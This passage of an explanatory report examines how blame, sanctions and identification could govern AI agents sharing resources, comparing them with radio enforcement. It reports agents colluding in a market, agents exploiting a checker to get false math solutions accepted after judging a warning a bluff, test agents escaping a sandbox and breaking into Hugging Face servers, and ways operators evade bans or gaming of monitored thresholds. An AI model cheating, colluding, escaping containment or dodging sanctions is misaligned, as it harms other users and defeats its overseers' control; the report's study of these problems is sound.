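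Blaming the earliest decisive error gives a single answer, but it can be unfair. Suppose one agent enters a wrong figure and a second agent, whose job is to check it, approves it. Correcting either mistake would have saved the task, yet the first agent always gets the blame. The first agent still gets the blame if the second makes a separate mistake that would have ruined the task anyway, because the rule is applied as if everything after the corrected step goes well.

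Other failures have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failed customer-service tasks to find the agent's action that made success impossible, and found one in only 11% of cases. In most of the others, the agent gave up while it could still have succeeded. They also cite a set of 143 logs, 81% of which contained more than one error, with an average of about four per log.

These studies cover teams that share a task and keep a common log. Agents from rival makers that exhaust a server's capacity would have no such log. The server could count the requests from each account, which would show how much each agent used if the accounts were genuine. But if every agent had stayed within its own limit, the counts would not show who was to blame, just as power readings would not for the 12 entrants.

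### Remedies for wrongful blame

The table roughly compares remedies using the earlier example of 10,000 entrants, ten of them offenders. It assumes that errors in repeated tests are independent, that offenders keep offending, and that an appeal clears nine out of ten innocent users and no guilty ones. For group liability, it assumes groups of 20, with one test and at most one offender per group.

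| Rule | Offenders punished | Honest users punished |
|---|---|---|
| Punish after one accusation | 9 | 100 |
| Require two tests to agree | 8 | 1 |
| Warn first, then punish a second accusation | 8 | 1 |
| Punish after one accusation, but allow appeals | 9 | 10 |
| Punish the whole group | 9 | 270 |

A higher standard of proof protects honest users with little downside if the tests are independent. Two receivers that share a software fault will wrongly flag the same user, so the second adds no evidence. For AI agents, an enforcer could count how many reviewers blame each step, as In and colleagues do to rank steps, and act only when all the reviewers agree, but many failures would then go unpunished.

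Graduated penalties give the same figures because a warning followed by a second accusation is also a second test, but the offender can offend again in the meantime. In the billboard case, the first warning came in April 2022, and T-Mobile was still reporting interference 50 months later. Graduated penalties also wouldn't work with StopSec because its changing pseudonyms hide repeat offenders.

Appeals work best when the penalty is large and takes effect slowly. The FCC gave Modern Holdings 30 days to respond to the citation in writing, by teleconference or in person. A ten-second ban on a radio would end before anybody could read the appeal, so the appeal could only correct the radio's record or compensate its owner. Appeals also favour users who can afford to keep good evidence.

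**Group liability** doesn't require finding a culprit, so it is the most natural response to cumulative harm. But it is unfair when one member caused the harm and the others can't control that member. A company that runs 20 radios can correct a faulty one, but 20 neighbours with equipment from different makers may not know which radio is faulty.

### What to measure before automating sanctions

An enforcer would need at least five figures before it let a machine punish users without human review:

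- the catch rate, measured separately for users who try to avoid detection;
- the wrongful punishment rate among users who have done nothing wrong, including when somebody tries to frame them;
- how common offences are;
- how often a false accusation against a user leads to another against the same user;
- how much of the harm has a single cause.

The wrongful punishment rate is especially important because a higher rate also means that longer sentences are needed to deter cheats. The radio tests recorded how often a receiver misread a mark and how quickly an interfering radio stopped, with at most three entrants, but they did not measure wrongful punishment directly. For AI agents, Who&When can't be used to measure how often a model would accuse somebody when nothing had gone wrong, because every log in the data set comes from a failed task.

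Small tests are not enough to establish how reliable a check is. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) describes an automatic check for faulty actions by AI agents that extract information from technical datasheets. The check raised no false alarms in 21 cases that a human reviewer considered clean, but with so few cases the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 13%. It caught only three of the six faulty cases.

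In the example with 10,000 entrants, the wrongful punishment rate would have to be about 1 in 10,000 for honest users to make up only a tenth of those punished. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is that low, an enforcer would have to test about 30,000 honest cases without a false accusation.

A lower standard could be enough for a brief sanction. If the detector in the example wrongly silenced 100 entrants for ten seconds each, they would lose about 17 minutes of transmission in total, compared with 100 days if it banned each of them for a day.

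## Do sanctions change what AI agents do?

Tracing harm to the right agent deters further harm only if the threat of a penalty changes what agents do. In the radio models, a user compares the likely penalty with the gain from cheating. An agent built on a language model acts on text, mainly its owner's instructions and a record of what has happened so far. It may overlook a penalty mentioned in that text, misread what triggers the penalty, or think the threat is a bluff. It may also decide that a fine is worth paying, as Woyach feared rich radio companies would.

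When an AI agent is sanctioned, its owner pays the fine or loses access to the shared resource. This affects the agent's choices only if its instructions or training give it a reason to avoid such losses. But an owner who keeps paying fines may replace the agent, so a sanction could work even if the agent never responds to it.

Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues argue in *Institutional AI* (2026) that training and written instructions can't guarantee good behaviour. A capable model may pursue goals that its developers never intended, and agents that behave well alone may collude when they interact. Pierucci and colleagues propose monitoring agents while they run and using rewards and penalties to make following the rules the more profitable choice. This requires agents to respond to incentives, but not to share anybody's values.

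*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that AI agents respond to sanctions. Teo tested Qwen 2.5 models in a repeated game where people usually contribute less to a shared pot as the rounds go by. The models' average contributions stayed level or rose. Telling the largest model that a round was the last made no difference at four of five randomness settings. Teo concludes that the models recognise the type of game and stick to one way of playing it. If so, a penalty would have little effect. However, these are small, older models, and Teo cites tests of more capable ones that did stop cooperating in the last round, so newer agents may play more strategically.

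### A fishery that agents can empty

The usual experiment is a fishing game called GovSim, which Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024. A group of agents shares a lake, and each agent decides how much to catch in each round. Most of the groups Piatti and colleagues tested failed to preserve the stock. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) reports that groups cooperated more when they read what would happen if everyone caught more than a certain amount.

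Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, uses a version with five agents and up to 12 rounds. In its simplest form, the rules are:

1. The lake holds at most 100 units of fish.
2. Each agent chooses its catch.
3. The fish left in the lake double, up to the limit of 100.
4. Each agent needs seven units per round. An agent that catches less draws on its savings, and if those run out it starves and leaves the game.

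The stock at the start of the next round is therefore

min(100, 2 × (stock − total catch))

Suppose the lake is full and each agent catches 10 units. The remaining 50 double to 100, so the agents could repeat this forever, each saving three units per round.

Now suppose one agent catches 30 units while the other four catch 10 each. The total catch is 70, and the remaining 30 units double to only 60. If all five then catch just the seven units they need each round, the stock falls to 50 and then to 30, too little to feed them all. They can still save the lake if each immediately cuts its catch to five units for one round and uses two from its savings. The stock then recovers to 70, enough for seven units each in every later round.

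The greedy agent gained 20 extra units, so a fine has to exceed 20 to deter it even if the group catches every offence. The fine doesn't put fish back in the lake, but the group could use it to feed members while the stock recovers.

### Overuse when nobody punishes it

Agents may drain a resource even when they will need it later. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) assigned four copies of a model to supply four users with electricity. Each agent could store power privately, add to a shared reserve, draw on the reserve at night or switch off some of its demand. The agents could not communicate or punish one another. Their instructions warned that heavy use could reduce future capacity, but did not ask them to preserve the reserve.

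The agents together needed 11 kilowatt-hours per round beyond what they could supply themselves. GPT, Gemini and Grok models all kept the reserve healthy when it could replace up to 13.75 kilowatt-hours per round, but they all overdrew it when it could replace only 9.17. In that case, the reserve averaged 39–58% below the level at which it recovers fastest over 24 rounds, depending on the model. A calculated plan kept the reserve at that level using the same choices the agents had, so the shortage did not make depletion inevitable.

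Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also calculated how self-interested users would act if they gave different weights to the future. Users that value the next round at 95% of the current one preserve the reserve, but at 90% they deplete it about as badly as the worst of the models did. This similarity in outcomes doesn't show that the models reasoned the same way. But if agents are that impatient, slow enforcement will hardly deter them, because at 90% per round, a penalty that arrives 20 rounds later counts for only 12% of an immediate one.

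Overusing a shared resource is more tempting in larger groups. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, had three models write selfish and public-spirited strategies and turn them into programs. In one of their games, a greedy agent takes twice as much from a common resource as a restrained one, which gives it two more units when the resource is full. If the others show restraint, the smaller stock then reduces what the greedy agent gets in the next round by about 0.31 units in a group of four, but only 0.016 in a group of 64. In the larger group, nearly all the deterrence would have to come from a penalty.

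Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of more successful users. On a scale from the worst possible result (0%) to the best (100%), groups of four scored 91% and groups of 64 scored 15%. In the larger groups, 81% of users ended up with selfish strategies. The programs could not learn from experience, but the population changed because users switched programs. A penalty that made selfish programs less profitable might therefore lead users to switch away from them, although Willis and colleagues did not test one.

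### Laws that agents write for themselves

In Rehm's experiment, agents could discuss the fishery after each round and propose laws written as short computer programs. A law could limit catches, fine members, redistribute savings or expel someone. If a majority approved a law, the software enforced it in every later round. Agents therefore had no trouble detecting offences or identifying who committed them, unlike most real enforcers.

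Rehm tested eight models in three versions of the lake, with five runs per model. A group succeeded if it completed all 12 rounds and nobody starved. In the two harsher versions, the lake's capacity shrank during the game:

| Version of the lake | Sustainable catch at the end (the group needs 35) | Success without laws | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abundant | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Under pressure | 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
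| Fatal scarcity | 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

Under abundance, 30 of 40 runs succeeded with laws, compared with 21 of 40 without them. This improvement of 22.5 percentage points is promising but uncertain, because it is statistically significant on its own (p = 0.035) but not after correction for the six comparisons that Rehm made (p = 0.211). Five of the eight models did better with laws and one did worse.

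The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of penalties, because the laws did more than impose them. Rehm's measure of how far agents overshot the sustainable catch fell only slightly under abundance, from 20.8 to 19.8. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from sharing food rather than from deterring greed.

Under fatal scarcity, the lake could not feed every agent even if they all obeyed perfectly. A catch of 28 units feeds exactly four agents, so the group had to expel a member, live off savings or let somebody starve. Agents often proposed expulsion but rarely approved it. Across all three lakes, they passed only 1.6% of the expulsion laws whose preview named the member who would have to leave.

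Rehm then asked agents to vote on different versions of one expulsion law. They approved it 8% of the time when the preview named the victim, and 55% of the time when the expulsion would happen later and the ballot named no one. Adding a note that expulsion required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning cut support for expelling another agent by 28 percentage points. The proposed law met none of these conditions. A note that the expelled agent would not survive cut support by only 10 points.

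In these votes, whether agents imposed the harshest sanction depended heavily on how the ballot described it. The agents were deciding who should leave a starving group, not how to punish an offender, but the result is still a reason for caution about having agents police one another.

Giving the group a treasury of 100 units and letting the models reason at greater length each raised the success rate under fatal scarcity from 2.5% to 27.5%. Letting one agent enact laws without a vote raised it only to 15%, an increase that was not statistically significant.

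### When agents punish one another

Teo's experiment tested peer punishment more directly. Four copies of a model played ten rounds, and each received 20 tokens per round. Every token an agent put in the shared pot returned 0.4 tokens to each of the four, so the contributor lost 0.6 tokens while the group as a whole gained 0.6. In the punishment version, an agent could then pay one token to take three from another member. An agent would gain three tokens by keeping back five, so one punishment would cancel the gain.

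Among people, this kind of punishment has raised contributions in the final round by about 12 tokens. In Teo's experiment, it lowered them at all six model sizes, by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens.

Agents often chose the wrong targets. At three of the six model sizes, agents that contributed more received more punishment. At two others, contribution and punishment were almost unrelated, and the largest model punished low contributors more. Teo considers the pattern unstable because it also changed with the wording of the instructions. Some of the agents' answers were unreadable, and the software counted these as decisions not to punish anybody.

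Poor aim can't be the whole explanation, because contributions also fell slightly with the largest model, which aimed best. The agents may not have connected losing tokens with their own contributions. But these were older models from one family, the largest with 32 billion parameters, so current agents may behave differently.

The main evidence in the study by Gupta and colleagues, which might seem to support peer punishment, comes from simple programs. Ten of these shared a renewable resource, and in each round every program picked another at random and could inspect and punish it. Even if every program always inspected and punished, a given offender would have a 35% chance, (8/9)⁹, of not being picked, so the catch rate could not exceed 65%. When the researchers switched punishment off after 15 rounds, cooperation collapsed faster.

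The programs followed fixed formulas and copied more successful neighbours. Gupta and colleagues replaced them with language models that judged for themselves whom to punish. In some tests they removed a vote on a shared rule, information about how the other agents were doing, or both, but they never removed punishment. Groups with neither the vote nor the information lasted 16 rounds on average, those with only the information 18, and those with only the vote 27. An agreed rule seems to have helped, much as discussion did in experiments on people, but the results don't show whether punishment contributed.

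The model also made a large difference. When the resource grew back quickly, groups running on DeepSeek-R1 often reached the 50-round limit, while those running on GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4 usually lasted about 30 rounds.

### Fines from a central authority

The strongest evidence for sanctions comes from *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), which tested the proposal of that name in a simulated market. Two agents ran rival firms that sold the same two products. The firms could make more money by dividing the market, so that each mostly sold one product and left the other to its rival. Dividing a market differs from overusing a common resource, but in both cases agents gain by harming others, here the customers.

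A monitoring program looked for signs that the firms had divided the market. It first issued a warning, then fined a firm 35%, 75% or 100% of its profit for the round, and as a last resort suspended it from the market. A firm could return to good standing by competing again. In every round, both agents read a notice about their status, the penalties and how to regain good standing.

The researchers compared this system with a market without rules and with one where the agents' instructions contained a written ban but nobody enforced it. They ran each version 90 times and scored collusion from 0 (none) to 4 (severe):

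| Rules | Average collusion score | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 50.0% |
| Written ban | 3.02 | 44.4% |
| Monitoring and sanctions | 1.82 | 5.6% |

The written ban had no reliable effect, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes that agents will follow a rule because it is in their instructions. With two copies of GPT-5 Mini, the average score rose from 2.93 to 3.60 under the ban. Sanctions lowered the score for all six combinations of models, including pairs from different companies.

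The threat of sanctions alone did not stop most firms from breaking the rules. The program imposed 427 fines, and only nine of the 90 runs had no warnings or penalties. Some agents may have changed their behavior after a fine, while others may have accepted it as a cost.

A fine fails to deter collusion when colluding still earns more on average than competing. Suppose dividing the market raises a firm's profit from 1,000 to 1,300 per round. If a 35% fine is certain, the firm keeps 845, so it should compete. If the program imposes that fine only half the time, the firm earns 1,072 on average and should keep colluding. Raising the fine to 75% for repeated offences, still imposed half the time, reduces the average to 812, which makes collusion less profitable than competing again.

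It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the fines. The notices kept reminding agents what the program was monitoring and how to satisfy it, whereas the written ban gave them no feedback. Information alone can change behaviour, as the warnings about overfishing did in GovSim. A market with the notices but no fines would have separated the effect of the information from the effect of the fines.

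The researchers also scored collusion with some of the same measures that triggered the penalties, so an agent might have learned to keep those measures low without competing much harder. Total profits were 16% lower than in the market without rules. Less collusion should lower profits, but the fines account for part of the drop. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents could learn to exploit fixed thresholds, and suggest further tests with three or more firms and with open communication between them.

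### A penalty that never came

In a 2026 experiment, Google DeepMind gave 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro a shared list of 71 mathematical problems, according to Clark in *Import AI 472*, a newsletter on AI research. The agents' instructions forbade cheating and warned that the system would detect any attempt and give it no credit, but nobody carried out this threat.

The agents had correctly solved 37 problems when one of them found a way to get false solutions accepted. Over the next 27 minutes, the group used it to get the other 34 marked as solved. Each problem marked as solved disappeared from the list, so the false solutions also removed problems that honest agents were still working on.

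Most agents never noticed. Of the 38 that did, 14 cheated, five of them after hesitating, and 24 refused or raised the alarm. Some agents concluded that the warning was a bluff because they saw that the system had accepted other agents' false solutions, which in effect taught them that cheaters were almost never caught.

The 24 objectors' behaviour is harder to explain by deterrence, since they could see that cheats went unpunished. Some sent bug reports or posted public warnings, and one stopped work in protest. But nobody read the reports as they came in, and the agents could not remove false solutions or penalise whoever submitted them. Clark reports that the researchers recommend graduated sanctions and a way to resolve disputes.

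This was one run with copies of one model, so the proportions may not apply elsewhere. It did not test whether sanctions would have stopped the cheating, but it suggests that an announced penalty can stop deterring agents within minutes if they see others escape it.

### Failures that penalties may not fix

Agents can also waste a common resource without breaking any rule, as the inactive agents did in the *Worse Together* experiments. As teams sharing the computing budget grew from four agents to 16, the percentage of agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% for one of the GPT models.

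Paliskara and colleagues found that adding a team leader improved the results of Claude teams of every size. The leader was an extra agent with no jobs of its own, which either advised the others or controlled the jobs itself. When the leader was instructed to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than a single agent serving everyone.

Clear priorities helped in a second task, where four users' agents competed to get software changes approved before a deadline. Separate agents running on Opus 5 achieved 81% of the best possible value, compared with 92% for one shared agent. A leader, a common list of priorities and an early decision about which change to drop raised the separate agents' result to 97%.

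In a third task, agents arranged group bookings and often finalised them before reading a message about another user's needs. Letting only a leader finalise the booking hardly helped. The researchers then changed the software so that an agent could not finalise anything until it had read its messages. When they repeated runs that had failed with Opus 5, 73% succeeded with this change, compared with 46% without it. The change prevented the mistake, so nobody had to detect it or assign blame.

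Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the unsafe behaviour in their AI teams to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams checked less and ignored more problems than agents working alone. Group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help, but putting one agent in charge of safety did. This is a reason to be cautious about penalising a whole team, because each member may still expect another to prevent the harm. A penalty might work better if one agent had a clear duty to prevent the harm, but the researchers did not test this.

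Agents built on the same model can also waste capacity by all making the same choice. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents had to divide themselves between options to complete up to eight jobs. Giving each agent a different number raised the average number of completed jobs from 6.00 to 7.25 for one model and from 5.04 to 7.25 for another. A third model always chose the same option regardless of its number. Giving all nine agents the same number helped much less, so the differences between the numbers mattered. A fine for overcrowding might make coordination worse in this setting if identical agents all reacted by leaving the crowded option at once.

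### A field test

A company that sells shared computing capacity could run a more convincing test than any of these simulations. It would need many separate pools of capacity, each shared by agents from several makers doing real work for their owners. It would randomly assign rules to whole pools rather than to individual agents, because how much one agent uses affects how much is left for the others in its pool.

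| Rule for the pool | What agents read | What follows overuse |
|---|---|---|
| Limit only | The limit | Nothing |
| Notices | The limit and a notice after each breach | Nothing more |
| Unannounced suspension | The limit | A temporary loss of access |
| Announced suspension | The limit, the penalty and a notice after each breach | A temporary loss of access |

The second and fourth rules would show whether penalties have any effect beyond that of information, which the market experiment could not show. The third would show whether agents respond to a penalty that their instructions don't mention. Owners would have to agree in advance that the company might suspend their agents. Some would probably tell their agents this, so the company should record any changes to instructions.

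The company should measure completed work as well as overuse, because a penalty could reduce overuse just by making agents stop working. It should also count wrongful suspensions and the new accounts that owners or agents open to get around a ban.

About 70 pools per rule would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one Rehm found under abundance. The test should run for several months, because owners may take that long to replace an agent that keeps losing access. If overuse fell within hours, while the software and instructions stayed the same, the agents themselves would be responding to the sanction, whereas a fall only after owners changed their agents would mean that the owners were responding.

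A second experiment could test whether agents weigh penalties as the radio models assume. In some pools, the company would punish one breach in five with a five-hour suspension, and in others it would punish four in five with a 75-minute suspension. Both rules suspend an offender for an average of one hour per breach, so an agent that considers only the average penalty should behave the same under either. If agents overused the resource much more under the first rule, a regulator could not make up for a low catch rate with longer suspensions.

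## Which radio arrangements can be applied to AI agents?

A radio is a single physical object whose signal fades with distance. Before it goes on sale, a laboratory can check that it stops transmitting when ordered. An AI agent is a running program that its owner can copy, rename, switch to another model or move to another country in minutes, and it can use many websites and computing services at once. An exclusion zone would not work against an agent, because it can reach almost any server from anywhere.

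Agents are easier to police than radio transmitters in one respect. A radio receiver can't block an unwanted signal, so the incumbent user experiences interference until the transmitter stops. A website or computing service receives separate requests and can reject them, usually with much less computing than it would take to answer them. It can therefore be protected without stopping the agent itself, as long as it can identify which requests to reject.

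| Radio arrangement | Counterpart for AI agents | Does it exist in 2026? | Who could run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | A register of agents and the people or companies answerable for them | Some national plans and technical drafts | Governments or internet bodies |
| Identifier in the signal | A digital signature on each request | Some websites check signatures, but the standard is unfinished | Websites and network companies |
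| Order to stop | Suspension of the account that supplies the agent's model | Yes, unless the owner runs the model privately | AI companies |
| Loss of access | A ban from one service or from many | Yes, mostly one service at a time | Each service, or a network company |
| Priority for incumbents | Serving people or full-price customers first | Yes, for some computing services | The resource's owner |

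Priority is the easiest of these to copy. Amazon's cloud business already sells spare computing capacity at a discount to buyers who accept that it can take the capacity back with two minutes' notice. A website could similarly serve people before agents at busy times, but only if it could tell them apart.

Stop orders are harder to apply. Suspending an agent's account cuts off the model it uses to choose its next action. But an owner who downloads a model and runs it on private hardware has no account to suspend, and stopping one agent may leave the helpers it created running.

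If permissions expire, as Chapin and Lehr's radio leases do, nobody has to find every copy of an agent to withdraw them. *Verifiable LEI model answers who sent an AI agent* (McConvey, 2026) describes a proposal from GLEIF, which oversees a global system of identity codes for companies. An agent that makes payments would carry proof of which organisation sent it, what it may do and for how long. When the proof expired, the agent could keep running, but services that checked the proof would refuse it.

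Bans can also escalate in stages. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI*, suggest first restricting an offending agent to low-value dealings, then excluding it for a fixed time, then barring it permanently. Exclusion from one service is much milder than spectrum jail, which also takes away a radio's home band. The nearest equivalent to spectrum jail would be the AI company suspending the account, which would stop the agent everywhere.

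### What an identifier would identify

Suppose an agent makes 17 copies of itself to fix a slow internet connection, and one of them breaks into a neighbour's network. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) use a similar story in *How to Count AIs* to ask whether the original and its copies are one agent or 18. They distinguish "thin" identification, which links an action to the human behind it, from "thick" identification, which picks out the agent itself, as something with stable goals that a penalty could influence.

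*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) points out that agents started from the same release share a version number and a hash, a short code calculated from the model's contents. Like a radio's model number, these labels narrow the search for the agent responsible but can't identify it.

Flanagan (2026) adds in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that a service may not need to know who an agent is. Knowing which software sent a request reveals little about whether to allow it, and an agent can prove it has permission without revealing who granted it. Policing a common resource usually requires only limited identification. A server needs to know whose allowance a request counts against, but not which of the 18 copies sent it.

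Several governments have started work on identifiers:

- **China** published a national standard for connecting AI agents in June 2026. It has seven parts, one of which covers identity codes, according to Cao (2026), in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*. The aim is a single identity system for all agents.
- **Estonia** announced plans the same month to give agents official digital identities. Ilves (2026), in *Built for Delegation*, explains that this would extend the country's existing system for delegating authority to agents that act for users. It would not make agents legal persons, despite some of the headlines.
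- **The United States** is at an earlier stage. In February, NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asked whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for one task, and how to revoke its keys. The paper drew more than 600 responses, but the demonstration project was still only planned in November, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. It concerns agents that businesses use in their own systems, so it may not help a website deal with strangers. In August, the intelligence official Doug Cossa said the government had no unified way to identify agents across its agencies, as PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports.

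The European Union also has a register, but *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that it records AI systems and their providers. That is closer to a list of certified radio models than to a database of working radios. The same paper describes a proposal by the legal scholar Werbach for tiers of registration modelled on company law. The basic tier would give each agent a unique identifier.

Agent Name Service, a private project described in *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, ties each agent's name to an internet domain, a certificate and a public log. Its specifications are still drafts. In November 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* said it was too early to tell whether agent identity schemes would work at scale. A year later, there are more schemes but still little evidence of how well they work in practice.

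Identifiers also pose a greater privacy risk for agents than for most radios. Flanagan gives the example of someone who asks an agent for a cheap flight that accommodates a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. If several services could link the agent's requests, they could piece together these details. Pseudonyms that change, like StopSec's, would reduce the risk but hide repeat offenders.

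### Tracing an agent that carries no identifier

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, but nothing in the traffic showed that OpenAI was responsible. OpenAI had separately noticed odd behaviour in its test, but the source became clear only when the two investigations connected.

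Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, use this case to explain why tracing agents is difficult. The victim sees what an agent does but not which account is behind it. The AI company has a log of every request to its model, linked to an account, but doesn't know which of its many customers' sessions caused the harm. They propose to connect the two:

1. An authorised investigator puts a distinctive marker, called a canary, where the agent will read it. This might be an unusual reference number in a reply to a customer-service message.
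2. The agent passes the text to its model, so the marker appears in the AI company's log.
3. The investigator sends the company the marker and the approximate time.
4. The company searches that part of its log and finds the account.

Unlike in StopSec, the victim's side supplies the mark, so operators don't have to register or identify themselves all the time.

A dishonest operator could filter out odd reference numbers, so Chocron and colleagues also use markers made of information the agent needs, such as a web page's combination of subject, layout and style. An operator who removes that information makes the agent worse at its task. In tests on agents that communicated with people, browsed the web and carried out cyberattacks, the simple markers worked almost perfectly when nobody tried to evade them, and the subtler ones withstood attempts to disguise them.

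The method can't trace agents whose owners run their own models. For other agents, it works only if the AI company cooperates and the agent is still reading what the investigator writes, so an agent that sends a burst of requests and leaves may never see the marker. Even so, this is the most practical counterpart to radio direction-finding so far, because it uses records that AI companies already keep.

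### When a new identity costs less than the penalty

A developer may be able to get around a ban on an AI agent by renaming it, whereas the owner of a banned radio has to replace the equipment. Idowu and colleagues describe a developer who responds to a sanction on "Model A" by releasing "Model A.1", with 1% of its parameters changed and a clean record. There is no agreed standard for how different a new version must be to count as a different agent.

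Let S be what a ban would cost an operator that accepted it, and K the cost of a new identity. An operator that can choose will pay whichever is less, so the threat deters an offence worth G only if

P_catch × min(S, K) > G

Suppose each offence gains an operator computing time worth $2, the service catches one offence in five, and a ban would cost $500 in lost business:

| Cost of a new identity | Loss when caught | Average loss per offence |
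|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1 | $0.20 |
| $15 | $15 | $3 |
| $1,000 | $500 | $100 |

If an identity costs $1, the operator commits an average of five offences before it is caught. It gains $10 from them and spends $1 on a new identity. Doubling the length of the ban makes no difference, because the operator uses the new identity instead of waiting for the ban to end. To make the offences unprofitable, the service has to catch more of them or make a new identity cost more than $10.

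A domain name costs roughly $15 a year, so a scheme that ties agents to domains could deter the offence in this example but not one worth $4. Any ban would also have to cover the whole domain, because its owner can create new names within it for free.

A service could instead ask newcomers for a deposit. At 5% interest, a $50 deposit costs an honest operator $2.50 a year, while a cheat who is banned loses the full $50. But an honest operator also loses the deposit if the service bans its agent by mistake. Alternatively, the service could limit new accounts' access. If full access is worth $5 a day and a new account gets a tenth of that for its first 30 days, a banned operator who starts again loses $135, but every honest newcomer loses the same amount.

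An operator can also weaken a ban by holding many identities at once. If it spreads its work evenly over 20 accounts, banning one removes only a twentieth of its access. Pearson, in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, notes that an agent could likewise spread its business over many legal identities, or share its secret key so that a signature no longer identified a particular signer.

Pearson's essay also discusses a remedy from the economist Shruti Rajagopalan, who compares an unregistered agent to a ship without a nationality, which every lawful port may turn away. Companies that sell computing power could refuse such agents, which would make it harder to operate without registration. These refusals wouldn't stop operators with their own hardware or stolen credentials.

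### The case for penalising the operator

The simplest way to deal with disposable agents is to penalise the operator, the person or company that deploys them. Radio regulators already take this approach; the FCC, for example, fines a transmitter's owner. An operator usually has money to lose and can repair a faulty agent, and the operator is still there after the agent is deleted. The penalty can also work even if the agent doesn't respond to it.

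Who should pay is less obvious when several companies contributed to the harm. Chocron and colleagues give the example of a misconfigured agent that checks prices so often that it overwhelms another company's service. The user may have chosen the wrong settings, the developer may have left out a limit on requests, and a third company may have supplied the model.

Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, proposes considering who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. In this example, the developer could have added a limit to every copy of the agent, which is a strong reason to make the developer pay if the limit was missing. If the user switched off a working limit, the case against the user is stronger.

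Kolt also warns against making liability depend on how closely an operator controlled its agent, because operators could then avoid liability by not supervising their agents at all. The American law of agency, which covers people who act on behalf of others, is a better model because it also holds employers and other principals responsible for carelessness in choosing, training or supervising an agent. However, it generally covers only foreseeable harm, and an operator may not foresee what an AI agent will do.

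A service could avoid arguments about what anyone intended or foresaw by charging for overuse of a common resource. If the contract allows 1,000 requests an hour and the agent makes 5,000, the account holder owes for the other 4,000. This works only when the parties have a contract, and a website usually has none with its automated visitors.

Some operators will have too little money for fines to deter them. A shell company with $1,000 in the bank can lose only $1,000, even if the fine is $25,000. Pearson suggests compulsory insurance, as for drivers, with premiums that rise after each claim. That would fail if agents could escape their records by changing identity.

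Arbel and colleagues object that human liability won't be enough once agents work for long periods without supervision. They propose the "A-corp", a company that AI agents run and identifiable humans own. It would hold the money and computing power the agents need, and every official act would require its digital certificate. The agents would have a reason to guard the certificate and obey the law, because a fine would leave them with fewer resources for their goals.

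The proposal fits the radio models well because it creates something lasting that can be penalised. But its main prediction, that agents sharing a company will organise themselves around common goals, is untested. Pearson also points out that an agent could act without its certificate to keep an action from being linked to the company.

### How websites control automated visitors

Websites are the best place to test these ideas, because they have dealt with automated visitors for decades and AI has made the problem worse. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in April 2025 that its bandwidth use for images and other media had grown by 50% since January 2024, mostly because of automated programs collecting material for AI. Such programs accounted for 35% of page views but 65% of its most expensive traffic. They cost more to serve because they also request obscure pages,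 which have to come from Wikimedia's main data centres, while people tend to read popular pages, which can be served from copies stored nearby.

The oldest control is robots.txt, a text file in which a site's owner lists the parts of the site that automated visitors should avoid. A newspaper might admit a search engine's crawler (a program that collects web pages) and ask AI crawlers to stay out. The file can't block a crawler that ignores it. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, made robots.txt a formal standard in 2022 and specified that the rules are not a form of access control.

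Compliance with robots.txt appears to have worsened. TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI companies for access, reported that 13% of AI bots' requests ignored the file in the second quarter of 2025, up from 3% in the last quarter of 2024. TollBit benefits if publishers think the file isn't working. Its count also depends on treating an agent that fetches one page for a user the same as a crawler that collects thousands, which some AI companies dispute.

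Sites can enforce limits themselves. A rate limit caps how many requests one address or account may make in a given time, and a blocklist blocks particular programs or addresses. Both are easy to get around. A program can give a false name, and an operator can spread 6,000 requests a minute over 1,000 addresses, so that each sends six a minute and looks like a person reading. The site then faces the same problem as a radio incumbent that receives interference from many weak signals.

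### Signed requests

A signature would let honest operators prove who they are. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out a method that an IETF working group has since taken up. The operator publishes a public key at a standard web address. Its agent signs each request with the matching private key and includes the public key's address. The website fetches the public key and checks the signature, which nobody could have produced without the private key.

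A related draft, IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), would let operators publish a "card" that states who they are, what their program is for and how many requests to expect. The card is similar to the details that a 3.5 GHz device sends to its database, except that nobody has to approve the card.

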